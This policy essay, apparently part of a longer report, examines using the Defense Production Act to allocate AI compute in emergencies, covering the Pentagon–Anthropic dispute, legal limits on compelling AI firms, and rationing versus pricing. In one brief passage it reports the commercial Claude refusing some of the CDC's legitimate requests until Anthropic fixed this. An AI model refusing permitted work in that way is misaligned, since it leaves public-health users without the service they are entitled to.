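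Under a compute agreement, each member might tell a government official, in confidence, how many accelerators it could free within a day, a week and a month. The official would match these offers to the claims. The members would agree on which of them would take on customers that another had displaced, and on common ways to move data and open accounts. They would have no reason to discuss their prices, and the agreement could forbid it.

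The procedure for making these agreements is slow. According to the Hudson Institute, the sponsoring department has to involve the attorney general, FEMA, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Congress and the *Federal Register* before detailed drafting can begin. Schadlow found only three agreements between 2018 and 2024, two of them in transport. FEMA's agreement on medical supplies took effect in August 2020, five months after the national emergency began. The companies' first detailed plan, for protective equipment, followed in December.

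The Justice Department used a faster route in the same emergency. In early April 2020 it wrote to five medical distributors that it did not intend to challenge their work with FEMA on supplies. It had promised to answer such requests within a week. Such a letter gives a company much less protection than a full agreement, because it doesn't stop customers or states from suing. It could still cover the first weeks of a cyberattack while companies drafted the agreement.

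Shipping offers the best working model. American shipping lines commit portions of their fleets to the military in three stages, and the government calls on the later stages only if it needs more ships. In return, they get priority for the military's peacetime cargo. The government could similarly favour cloud companies that have committed accelerators when it awards ordinary computing contracts. The large framework contracts the Pentagon already uses would be a convenient way to do this.

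The weakness of voluntary membership is that a company can stay out, and one that joins can still dispute what it promised. The companies best placed to join are also the largest, so they might divide the government's work among themselves and leave out small cloud providers. Officials would have to publish the criteria for joining and bring in independent engineers to check the members' offers.

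| Model | Who decides | Hold over companies | Time to set up | Main weakness for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Warp Speed | Two secretaries with one goal | Purchases and rated orders | About two months | No method for rival claims |
| DPA Committee today | Nobody, since it only reports | None | Already exists | No director |
| DPA Committee under H.R. 7688 | OMB's director coordinates departments | Indirect, through departments' orders | Months after the bill passes | No clear power to divide supply |
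| Voluntary agreement | Members, with officials present | The members' own commitments | Five months or more | Companies can stay out |

A government could combine the voluntary agreement, which deals mainly with supply, with the committee, which deals mainly with claims. The agreement would let companies offer machines and move customers, while a stronger committee limited what departments could ask for. The government could also provide funding, as Warp Speed did, since companies would offer more capacity if they knew they would be paid for it. Rated orders would then be needed mainly for companies that refused to join, or for a shortage too large for voluntary offers to cover.

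### The Super Intelligence Force and proposals for compute

Few people have written about a body of this kind specifically for AI. *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a Hamiltonian Journal essay by Benson Pham, a recent graduate of San Diego State University, comes fairly close. It proposes a National AGI Consortium to speed the development of artificial general intelligence. The consortium would coordinate permits and grid connections for data centres, arrange shared access to government computers, and fund research that no single company would pay for. Companies would match federal money and hold most of its board seats.

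Pham borrows this design from SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 American chip companies formed in the 1980s. The companies and the Defense Department each paid half of its $200 million annual budget. In 1994, SEMATECH's board voted to stop taking federal money after the 1996 fiscal year. Pham cites this vote as evidence that such a body can limit itself.

The consortium would expand capacity over years, not allocate it in an emergency. A private majority makes sense on a board that funds research for all its members, but on an allocation board it would let the companies with the most compute decide whose customers to displace. Pham recognises the risk that companies will use such programmes for their own benefit. His remedies, which include independent audits and a requirement that Congress renew the consortium every five years, would also suit an allocation body.

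The Trump administration has created a new AI body with a different purpose, which is to coordinate federal work on AI. On 4 October 2026 the president named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead this "Super Intelligence Force". The other members he named are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group will answer to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

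The president did not explain what powers the Super Intelligence Force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Clayton said the Force would review current law and explore what Congress might do. It has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due at about the start of February 2027. Clayton's main priority is how AI companies report incidents and how government and industry respond (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). The Justice Department has set up its own task force to deal with Clayton's group and coordinate prosecutions involving AI (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)).

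Some of the Force's members would be useful to a planning body. The FTC's chairman takes part in approving voluntary agreements, and the head of the personnel office could speed up engineer hiring. But none of the four runs the Commerce or Energy Department, which hold most of the DPA's powers over chips and electricity. Two of them, Clayton and Michael, come from agencies that would be among the largest claimants.

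The reporting system Clayton wants could still help. A company with a secure channel for reporting an AI system's misbehaviour to officials could also use it to report spare accelerators. The Force could easily add that to its recommendations, although Clayton's public remarks so far have been about harm from AI, not shortages of compute.

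## What can private owners refuse?

A planning body could decide who should receive accelerator-hours, but private companies would have to supply them. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused contract terms that the Defense Department demanded, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against it. He never publicly carried out the threat, so no court has ruled on whether the Act would have let him. The dispute is still the best evidence of what an AI company can refuse and what consequences it could face.

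### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary terms, permitting offensive cyber operations, for example. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

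In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

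Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The disagreement was therefore mainly about who sets the limits. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. Amodei responded to this concern by repeatedly offering to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

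On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work or use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

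The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told defence contractors to end all business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth signed a formal determination. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

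Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | Officials retaliated against criticism | No violation |

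In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government. Her order let the Pentagon choose another supplier, but not punish Anthropic beyond that (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

The statute before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that a supplier may "otherwise manipulate" the design or operation of a product. The majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude to decline certain tasks, and that its motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

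On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three rulings that favoured the executive.

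Until then, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though other federal agencies may use it. The $200 million agreement was small for a company with a market value of almost $2 trillion in November. The ban on contractors' use of Claude mattered more, and Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

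Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a company may refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon may then exclude it from the defence supply chain. The same reasoning could apply to a cloud company that built limits on military use into its service. But excluding Amazon or Microsoft would deprive the military of much of the compute it wanted.

### First place in the queue

A government could make three kinds of demand on a company like Anthropic, and the DPA supports some much better than others. The easiest to defend is a demand for priority access to an existing service. Section 101(a) of the Act lets the president require that orders he considers necessary for national defence "take priority over performance under any other contract or order".

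Under this power, the Pentagon could have its requests to Claude served before those of commercial customers, on Anthropic's usual terms and price. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the authority well established and notes that it was not at issue in the dispute. Most emergency orders for compute would be of this type, because hyperscalers already rent out accelerators.

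A company could still object to the size of an order. If the Pentagon placed rated orders for 60% of a hyperscaler's accelerators, the company might argue that this amounted to controlling the civilian market, which the president can do only after making the two findings on scarcity and hardship. The government would answer that one company's accelerators are not the whole market. It would probably win, but its argument would be weaker if it placed similar orders with all five of the largest owners.

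### A contract the company does not want

The same sentence of the Act lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of priority orders by anyone he finds capable of filling them. Owners therefore cannot refuse an order under the regulation because they dislike military customers. Whether they can refuse because of unwanted terms is a harder question, and Hegseth's main demand was for the same model without the two contractual prohibitions.

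The government could argue that this would leave the product unchanged, because Claude's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) would stay the same. It could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary. Those words seem to cover a condition that the military may use the service for any lawful purpose.

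Anthropic could argue that it sells no version of Claude without these prohibitions, so the government would be ordering a service that does not exist. It could also argue that the Act lets the president compel acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which concerns the order in which work is done, not the content of a contract. The priorities regulation also lets a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". The two prohibitions had been in Anthropic's military terms from the start.

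The regulation allows that refusal unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, so the government could remove the defence. The government could also point out that Anthropic had already relaxed other terms for the military.

Legal opinion is divided. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks neither side's argument is a "slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. Dodge, who proposed a public cloud under the DPA, expects the government to lose. He told the Associated Press that the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

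The two court cases could complicate both arguments. The California court found that the prohibitions were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the military's version of Claude. That finding would help the government under the DPA, because removing a contract term does not change a product. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's ban partly because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself. If so, removing them means changing the product, which is much harder to compel.

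### A changed product

The DPA does not expressly let the president order a company to redesign what it sells. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes work needed to develop "a critical technology item". Officials could argue that retraining Claude to stop declining certain military tasks is a service of this kind.

However, the priorities regulation normally lets a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". Baker reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the broader view that officials can make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily supply. He objects that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to grant that power. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of executive claims to sweeping powers under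 vague statutes, and recently struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs on such grounds.

The nearest precedent is from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI asked courts to make Apple help unlock iPhones, in one case by writing new software. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law from 1789 that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. In a New York case, a magistrate judge refused because the government was asking for "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The DPA is a stronger basis, since Congress wrote it to compel companies. But judges might still hesitate to order a company to build something the company considers unsafe. Dodge says the government has never used the DPA to do that.

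Cloud companies could face milder versions of the same demand. Officials might order a company to build a new cluster for secret work, or to write software that shows the government what its customers are running. A company that already sells secure clusters would have little ground to refuse an order for another, but the monitoring software would probably count as a new product.

A company that ignored an order it thought unlawful would still risk criminal penalties. Bullock expects such a company to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which can take only days. Many companies would settle before that. Baker observes that the possibility of officials using a power can be enough to persuade a company to agree.

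### Speech, property and the steel mills

The First Amendment helped Anthropic in California because officials had punished it for publicly criticising the government. Courts have not settled whether the amendment also protects the design of an AI model. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression, but several justices doubted that this covers every algorithm.

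Anthropic could argue that its choices about what Claude refuses are editorial, so an order to retrain it would force the company to express values it rejects. The government could cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court let Congress require law schools to admit military recruiters, because hosting a recruiter did not mean a school endorsed the military.

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption code. A district court held that source code, which people can read, was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. On that view, the government could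 more easily defend an order to keep running an existing model than an order to write new training code. An order for accelerator-hours would raise hardly any speech issue, since renting out a machine expresses nothing.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A rated order rarely leads to a dispute over compensation, because the government pays the supplier's normal price. Taking over a whole facility could cost the government much more than rent. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the army had taken over an Omaha laundry during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for the customers the owner lost as well as for the use of the plant. A hyperscaler whose customers moved to a competitor during a takeover would make the same claim for far larger sums.

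Model weights are probably property too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets. If officials demanded a copy of Claude's weights, Anthropic could claim compensation for any value it lost as a result, but the judge would have little basis for setting the amount.

Displaced customers have weaker claims, and whether they are compensated depends on what they own. In 1917 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of steel plate for the following year. Omnia, a trading company, lost a contract to buy some of that steel below the market price. In 1923 the Supreme Court held that Omnia was owed nothing, because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. International Paper won its case in 1931. It leased water from a canal at Niagara Falls, and lost the water when the government requisitioned the power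 company's electricity. The Court treated this loss as a taking of International Paper's own property.

A start-up that bought accelerator-hours from Amazon would resemble Omnia. A developer that leased a whole building, including the machines inside it, would have a better argument that it was more like International Paper.

The limits on the president's own power come mainly from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the 1952 steel mills case. The usual test is in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress has decided.

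A rated order for existing compute falls in the strongest category. Seizing a data centre would probably fall in the weakest, because Congress let the DPA's requisition power lapse in 1953 and has not restored it. An order to retrain a model is harder to place. The government would argue that the Act's broad wording authorises it, and the company would argue that Congress has never considered such an order.

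*Youngstown* is also relevant to how much judges defer to the government in wartime. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April 2026 to suspend the ban on Anthropic, it said it would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgement during an active conflict. In 1952 American troops were fighting in Korea and President Truman said their weapons depended on the steel mills, but the Supreme Court ruled against him. The comparison is limited because Truman had taken over private companies, while the Pentagon was deciding what to buy for itself.

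### Information without supply: the 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 raised doubts about using the DPA on AI before the Anthropic dispute did. It required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models, how they protected the weights, and what they found in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It also covered computing clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s at their 8-bit speed.

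Republican critics called this overreach. They could argue that the Act exists to secure supplies for national defence, but the order did not buy, speed up or redistribute anything. It used an emergency production law as a substitute for AI safety legislation that Congress had not passed.

The reply is that Title VII of the Act authorises information-gathering as a step towards using the other powers. Officials need to know how much compute exists before they can allocate it, and the Commerce Department regularly surveys industries without placing an order afterwards. This is a good argument for requiring reports on clusters, which a planning body would need. It is less convincing for red-team results. The military needs to know whether it can rely on AI models, but the executive order applied to large models whether or not the government planned to use them.

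No court settled the question. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Rozenshtein thinks the 2023 order would make it harder for a company in Anthropic's position to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all. But he considers the order weak support for what Hegseth threatened, because requiring a company to answer questions, as the order did, is much less intrusive than requiring it to sell a product on terms it has rejected.

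### The people who run the machines

A legal right to compute is of little use without people who can operate the hardware. A rated order does not stop a company's engineers from resigning, and competitors would want to hire them.

Staff may also object to the work. In 2018 Google let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage expire after thousands of its employees protested. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, a competitor of both companies. Staff are most likely to object to military orders, since few engineers would refuse to help hospitals in a pandemic.

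How much the government depends on a company's staff varies with what it is using. The military's version of Claude runs without Anthropic having access to it, and the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A government could probably keep running a model for months without its developer's help, but it would miss out on newer versions and on support when something went wrong. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this.

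A data centre needs its staff every day to deal with faults like the storage problem on Lablup's cluster. An unwilling cloud company could supply the number of accelerators ordered and then be slow to help fix faults. Officials would find it very hard to prove that the delay was deliberate. They could put government engineers on site, but those engineers would not know the company's software or network.

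The owner can also shut off the service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after finding evidence that supported reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians. An American company that did this while under a rated order would risk prosecution, but the government would lose the service in the meantime.

### Few owners and many claims on each machine

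Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which was largely true for AI models. But five companies own 71% of compute, so if one of them refused a large order, the other four might not have enough spare machines to fill it. A hyperscaler can therefore bargain harder over terms than a model developer can, even when the law favours the government. However, hyperscalers also want federal contracts, data centre permits and chip export licences, so officials can press them without using the DPA.

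Several companies may also have a claim on the same machines. Anthropic rents most of its compute, so an order to Amazon could take accelerators away from Anthropic without giving the government access to Claude.

Lenders may also have a claim. In 2023 CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion with its Nvidia chips as security. Lenders in such deals usually rely on income from particular customers for repayment. If a rated order displaced one of those customers, the government's payments might replace the income, but the change could still breach the loan's terms. Section 707 protects the borrower from damages, but it is less clear that it would stop a lender from demanding early repayment.

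The roughly 28% of the world's compute outside the United States is even harder for the US government to reach. An American parent company could choose to help, but the host country has its own powers over the machines. The Dutch order to Nexperia showed that controlling a company's head office may give a government little control over its operations abroad.

### Companies that agree

Most AI companies did not refuse. Before Hegseth's deadline, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) had accepted them for classified work. Eight companies have since agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. They had commercial reasons to agree, and it is impossible to tell how much the treatment of Anthropic influenced them.

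Willing suppliers help the government in an ordinary year, but they could leave it too dependent on the suppliers' preferred terms. Freedom Bunker reports that on 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was still calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two prohibitions in the court record.

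Even so, the two sides kept talking. Just after the designation, the department told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a contract. In August, Judge Lin noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's model for finding and repairing software weaknesses. Defenders would want such a model in the first hours of a large cyberattack.

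## When is compulsion better than paying more?

Most AI companies have agreed to work with the government, so in many emergencies officials could get compute by paying more. Compulsion works better when suppliers cannot add machines in time, or when the people who need compute most urgently have the least money. It becomes a disadvantage when the emergency lasts long enough for suppliers to build more.

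### A fixed supply of 100 units

Suppose cloud companies have 100 units of compute to rent, normally at $3 each, and can't add any more for six months. An emergency raises demand to 150 units. All the numbers are invented.

| User | Units wanted | Most it can pay per unit | Units received if price decides | Units received if officials put medical users first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising firms | 40 | $12 | 40 | 40 |
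| AI start-ups | 60 | $9 | 60 | 10 |
| Hospitals | 20 | $5 | 0 | 20 |
| Vaccine laboratory | 30 | $4 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 150 | | 100 | 100 |

If the price floats, it settles between $5 and $9, supply stays at 100 units, and the advertisers and start-ups buy them all. If officials put the hospitals and the laboratory first, the other users compete for the remaining 50 units.

The government could get the same result by giving the hospitals and the laboratory about $230 on top of what they could already pay, which would let them outbid the start-ups. The start-ups lose 50 units either way. But many machines are under contract, so a government relying on money would have to persuade and pay each customer to give them up, while a rated order doesn't require the customers' consent.

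Over three years, a price near $9 gives owners a strong reason to build. Once they have 150 units, the price has to fall to $4 to fill them all, and every user gets what it wanted. If officials instead froze the price at $3 and kept rationing, owners would have much less reason to build and the shortage might last for years.

The supply of fuel from American oil refineries hardly changes in the short run. In October 2026 the Energy Department offered refineries up to $150 million under the Defense Production Act and predicted millions of extra gallons of fuel a day, according to BIC Magazine's *DOE deploys defense funds to resuscitate U.S. refineries*. In CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, Tom Kloza, an adviser to Gulf Oil, said refiners had "no slack" and needed months or quarters to bring units back. Even six million extra gallons a day would be about 1% of the country's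 output of gasoline and diesel-type fuels.

### What prices reveal and what they miss

A hospital's bid for compute reflects its budget rather than the harm to patients if its scan-reading software stops. In 1977 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that rationing tends to get a scarce good to those who need it most when incomes are very unequal and needs are similar. Prices do better when needs vary widely and incomes are similar. Budgets and needs for compute both vary enormously, so his result supports having officials reserve a share for a few essential users and let everyone else bid for the rest.

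Prices also work badly when only one seller has what the government needs. If the government needs 20,000 accelerators on one fast network and only one suitable cluster exists, the customer using it can demand almost any sum to leave. High prices would also do little to reduce data centres' electricity use in a shortage, because power is a small part of their costs.

The main weakness of rationing is that officials lack information. A start-up knows whether a month's delay would be a nuisance or would bankrupt it, but an official has to guess. Schadlow reports that even the Defense Department's DPA offices are often understaffed and lack the expertise to evaluate many potential projects.

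The government could hold a reverse auction, asking cloud customers what payment they would accept to pause for 30 days and taking the lowest offers. Customers who could easily wait would mostly ask for the least. Grid operators already pay some electricity users to cut demand in a similar way. An auction might take several days, which would be fast enough for a pandemic but too slow for a cyberattack.

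Rationing also encourages hoarding. If cloud customers expect officials to cut everyone's compute by the same percentage, they have a reason to reserve more in advance than they need. Those reservations could cause a shortage before the emergency affects the data centres.

Compulsion can also weaken the incentive to build. Suppose an owner expects rents to triple in one year out of ten. Over the decade, it would earn the equivalent of 12 ordinary years' rent. If the government always froze rents in the year they would have tripled, the owner would earn only ten years' rent, a sixth less, and would probably keep fewer spare machines.

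Present law limits that damage. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let the DPA's power to set prices expire in 1953. A supplier can still charge the government its usual price. The greater risk is to customers, because a long contract for compute is worth less if the government may interrupt it. The lenders who finance data centres also rely on those contracts.

### The government as a small buyer

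The government should be able to meet modest needs by paying for them. The pandemic programme of 50,000 accelerators for 90 days would cost about $145 million at the owners' cost, on IFP's figures, and perhaps $430 million at triple that price, which is still small for a pandemic response.

Using two million accelerators for a year in a war would cost about $24 billion at the same rate, nearly twice the $13.1 billion that Congress has appropriated for the DPA since the 2020 fiscal year. The government has to pay for what it buys through a rated order, so officials would need money from Congress whether or not they used compulsion.

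Government money would also add little to what companies already spend. Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter to 25 October 2026 were about eight times all the DPA money appropriated since 2020. The $750 million that the DPA Fund can carry over equals about 15 hours of those sales. Extra federal money for ordinary accelerators would mostly raise prices or pay for machines companies were going to buy anyway.

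Munitions are a useful contrast because the government is almost the only customer, yet even with long contracts it gets new supply slowly. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Invokes Cold War-Era Law to Boost Munitions Production* reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon announced the first of several seven-year agreements to increase missile production, and that companies including Lockheed Martin and RTX agreed to invest in factories. Congress still had to approve the deals and the funding. Officials told the newspaper that completely replacing the missiles used in the Iran war could take up to six years.

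Paying more can achieve a great deal given enough time. In testimony to the House, Tucker (2024) credits President Roosevelt's use of the powers that preceded the Defense Production Act with raising American aluminium production seven-fold in the 1940s. The case for doing the same with AI accelerators is weaker, because chip companies don't lack customers or capital, and new factories take years to build whoever pays for them.

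Federal money would do more for things that are useful only in an emergency, which private investors have little reason to buy. Examples include spare transformers, a rotating stock of finished servers and some of the packaging capacity outside Taiwan. R Street's *Stop Misusing and Abusing the Defense Production Act* sets a similar test. The free-market think tank accepts the DPA for security needs that the market does not meet, but objects to using it opportunistically.

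### How elastic is "national defense"?

Compulsion and subsidies both depend on a finding that something serves national defence, and critics think this finding has become too easy to make. In an essay for Cato, Grabow describes an "ever-expanding definition" of national defence that lets presidents of both parties subsidise favoured industries.

The definition of national defense has expanded. The 1950 Act covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other government bodies "directly or indirectly concerned with national defense". According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection and restoration of infrastructure in 2003. In 2009 it added homeland security and help for other countries' critical infrastructure.

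Title III funding also grew later. Congress provided $952 million in the ten fiscal years from 2010 to 2019 and at least $4.4 billion in the six from 2020 to 2025, excluding the $10 billion for the pandemic. The yearly average rose nearly eight-fold.

Defenders can reply that Congress itself widened the definition, so presidents who use it broadly are following the law. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, points out that the Act makes renewable energy a national defense priority. This weakens the charge that President Biden stretched the Act when he used it for clean energy, though the Congressional Research Service notes that some members of Congress opposed him. Farber's point does not answer Grabow's complaint that the law is too broad.

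American Affairs' *Economic Security Is National Security* credits the DPA with speeding up production of ventilators, protective equipment and vaccines in the pandemic, and with helping to end a shortage of baby formula. Compulsion should work best in urgent shortages of specific goods like these, so these cases are weaker evidence for using the DPA to support coal plants or refineries for years.

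Rated orders can also look more productive than they are. In Reason's *The Defense Production Act Has Become a License for Central Planning*, Philip Rossetti of R Street criticises President Biden and says the Act has mainly reorganised the market, to the detriment of whoever loses the resources. His point holds for the 100 units above, but not for purchases that lead someone to build a new factory.

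On 13 March 2026 the Energy Department used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to order Sable Offshore, an oil company, to resume pumping in California, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Trump Wields the Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* (2026). State regulators had kept the company's pipeline shut after an oil spill in 2015. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, supports the DPA but wants it used for all kinds of energy. If courts let such orders override state regulators, an administration might try to use one for a data centre that a state had refused to let operate.

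Officials can also cite national security to cut energy supply. In December 2025 the Interior Department did this when it stopped work on an offshore wind farm in Virginia, according to Reason's *Trump promised to undo Biden’s energy agenda. Instead, he changed who benefits* (2026). The libertarian magazine calls such claims bogus. The department said publicly that turbines interfere with radar, which is a real problem, but the first Trump administration had approved the site plan in 2017. The developer now expects to finish the wind farm in late 2027, and it should supply about 1.1 GW on average in the state with the most data centres.

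### Who received the energy money

Grabow's concern about favoured industries is easier to judge from how officials have spent the $1 billion that Congress appropriated for the DPA in July 2025.

Roll Call describes three announcements in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections:

- **New York.** Representative Mike Lawler joined two cabinet secretaries to announce $42 million for the Constitution Pipeline, which he supports and state officials have opposed. Forecasters rated his race a toss-up.
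- **Virginia.** Representative John McGuire, who also faced a strong challenger, attended the announcement of up to $50 million for power lines.
- **Texas.** Vice-President JD Vance announced support for a refinery in Tyler while campaigning for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate in a close Senate race.

The administration defends the spending on security grounds. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said the coal projects would protect domestic supply chains, and his department said the Oakland terminal would support exports to allied nations, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan (Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity*). Taylor Rogers, a White House spokeswoman, described the April determinations as protecting "our economic and national security" (The Straits Times' *Trump invokes wartime powers to fund new energy projects*,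 2026).

The evidence of favouritism towards fossil fuels is strong, since the White House and Republican lawmakers had those projects in mind from the start. The evidence that officials chose particular projects to win elections is weaker. Politicians of every party like to attend announcements, a pipeline can be useful and popular at once, and Oakland is one of the most Democratic cities in the country. Settling the question would require the rejected applications and their scores.

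Favouritism would be harder to notice in compute orders than in grants. A grant appears in a press release, but an order that delays one company's training run by a month might stay confidential and could help a competitor a great deal. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, a 2025 article in a Marine Corps University journal, found that agencies had used the Act inconsistently and with uneven coordination, and recommended clarifying whether it is for emergencies or for routine policy. The distinction would matter for compute because permanent "emergency" powers would give officials permanent influence over which AI companies got ahead.

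### Pooling the nation's compute in one project

The most ambitious form of compulsion would put most of the country's AI compute into a single government project. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI how much this would speed up AI training. They neither recommend nor predict such a project.

They imagined a project, started by the US government, that combined private compute and spent a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. Apollo's peak share of GDP would be about $244 billion a year. They calculated that three years of such spending would buy roughly the equivalent of 27 million H100s and allow a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the trend.

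Consolidation without other substantial help would bring scaling forward by about a year. By one estimate, pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. In Epoch's trend, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, so the project would skip about one year of growth. The time saved, in years, is the logarithm of the increase in compute, expressed as a multiple, divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

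| What the project pools | Compute compared with the largest developer | Years saved if runs grow 4-fold a year | Years saved if runs grow 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho's estimate, July 2025 | 4–5 times | 1.0–1.2 | 1.5–1.8 |
| Five leading developers, December 2025 | 3.6 times | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| All AI compute running in the US, December 2025 | 6.8 times | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The last two rows apply the same method to Epoch's later estimates of who uses compute. The results are rough because the estimates for individual developers are uncertain. They suggest that Berg and Ho's figure of about a year still holds if the government pools only the leading developers' machines. Taking all American AI compute would save a few more months but would also shut down nearly every other AI service in the country.

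The spending assumption has become outdated much faster. Berg and Ho projected that US spending on AI hardware would average about $230 billion a year without a national project. Nvidia's data-centre sales now run at about $430 billion a year worldwide, and roughly $310 billion of that would be American if the US still receives 72% of the world's compute. On the same assumption, the US had probably received about 29 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. Berg and Ho expected 27 million by the end of 2027, but they left out chips from Google and Amazon, which the 29 million includes.

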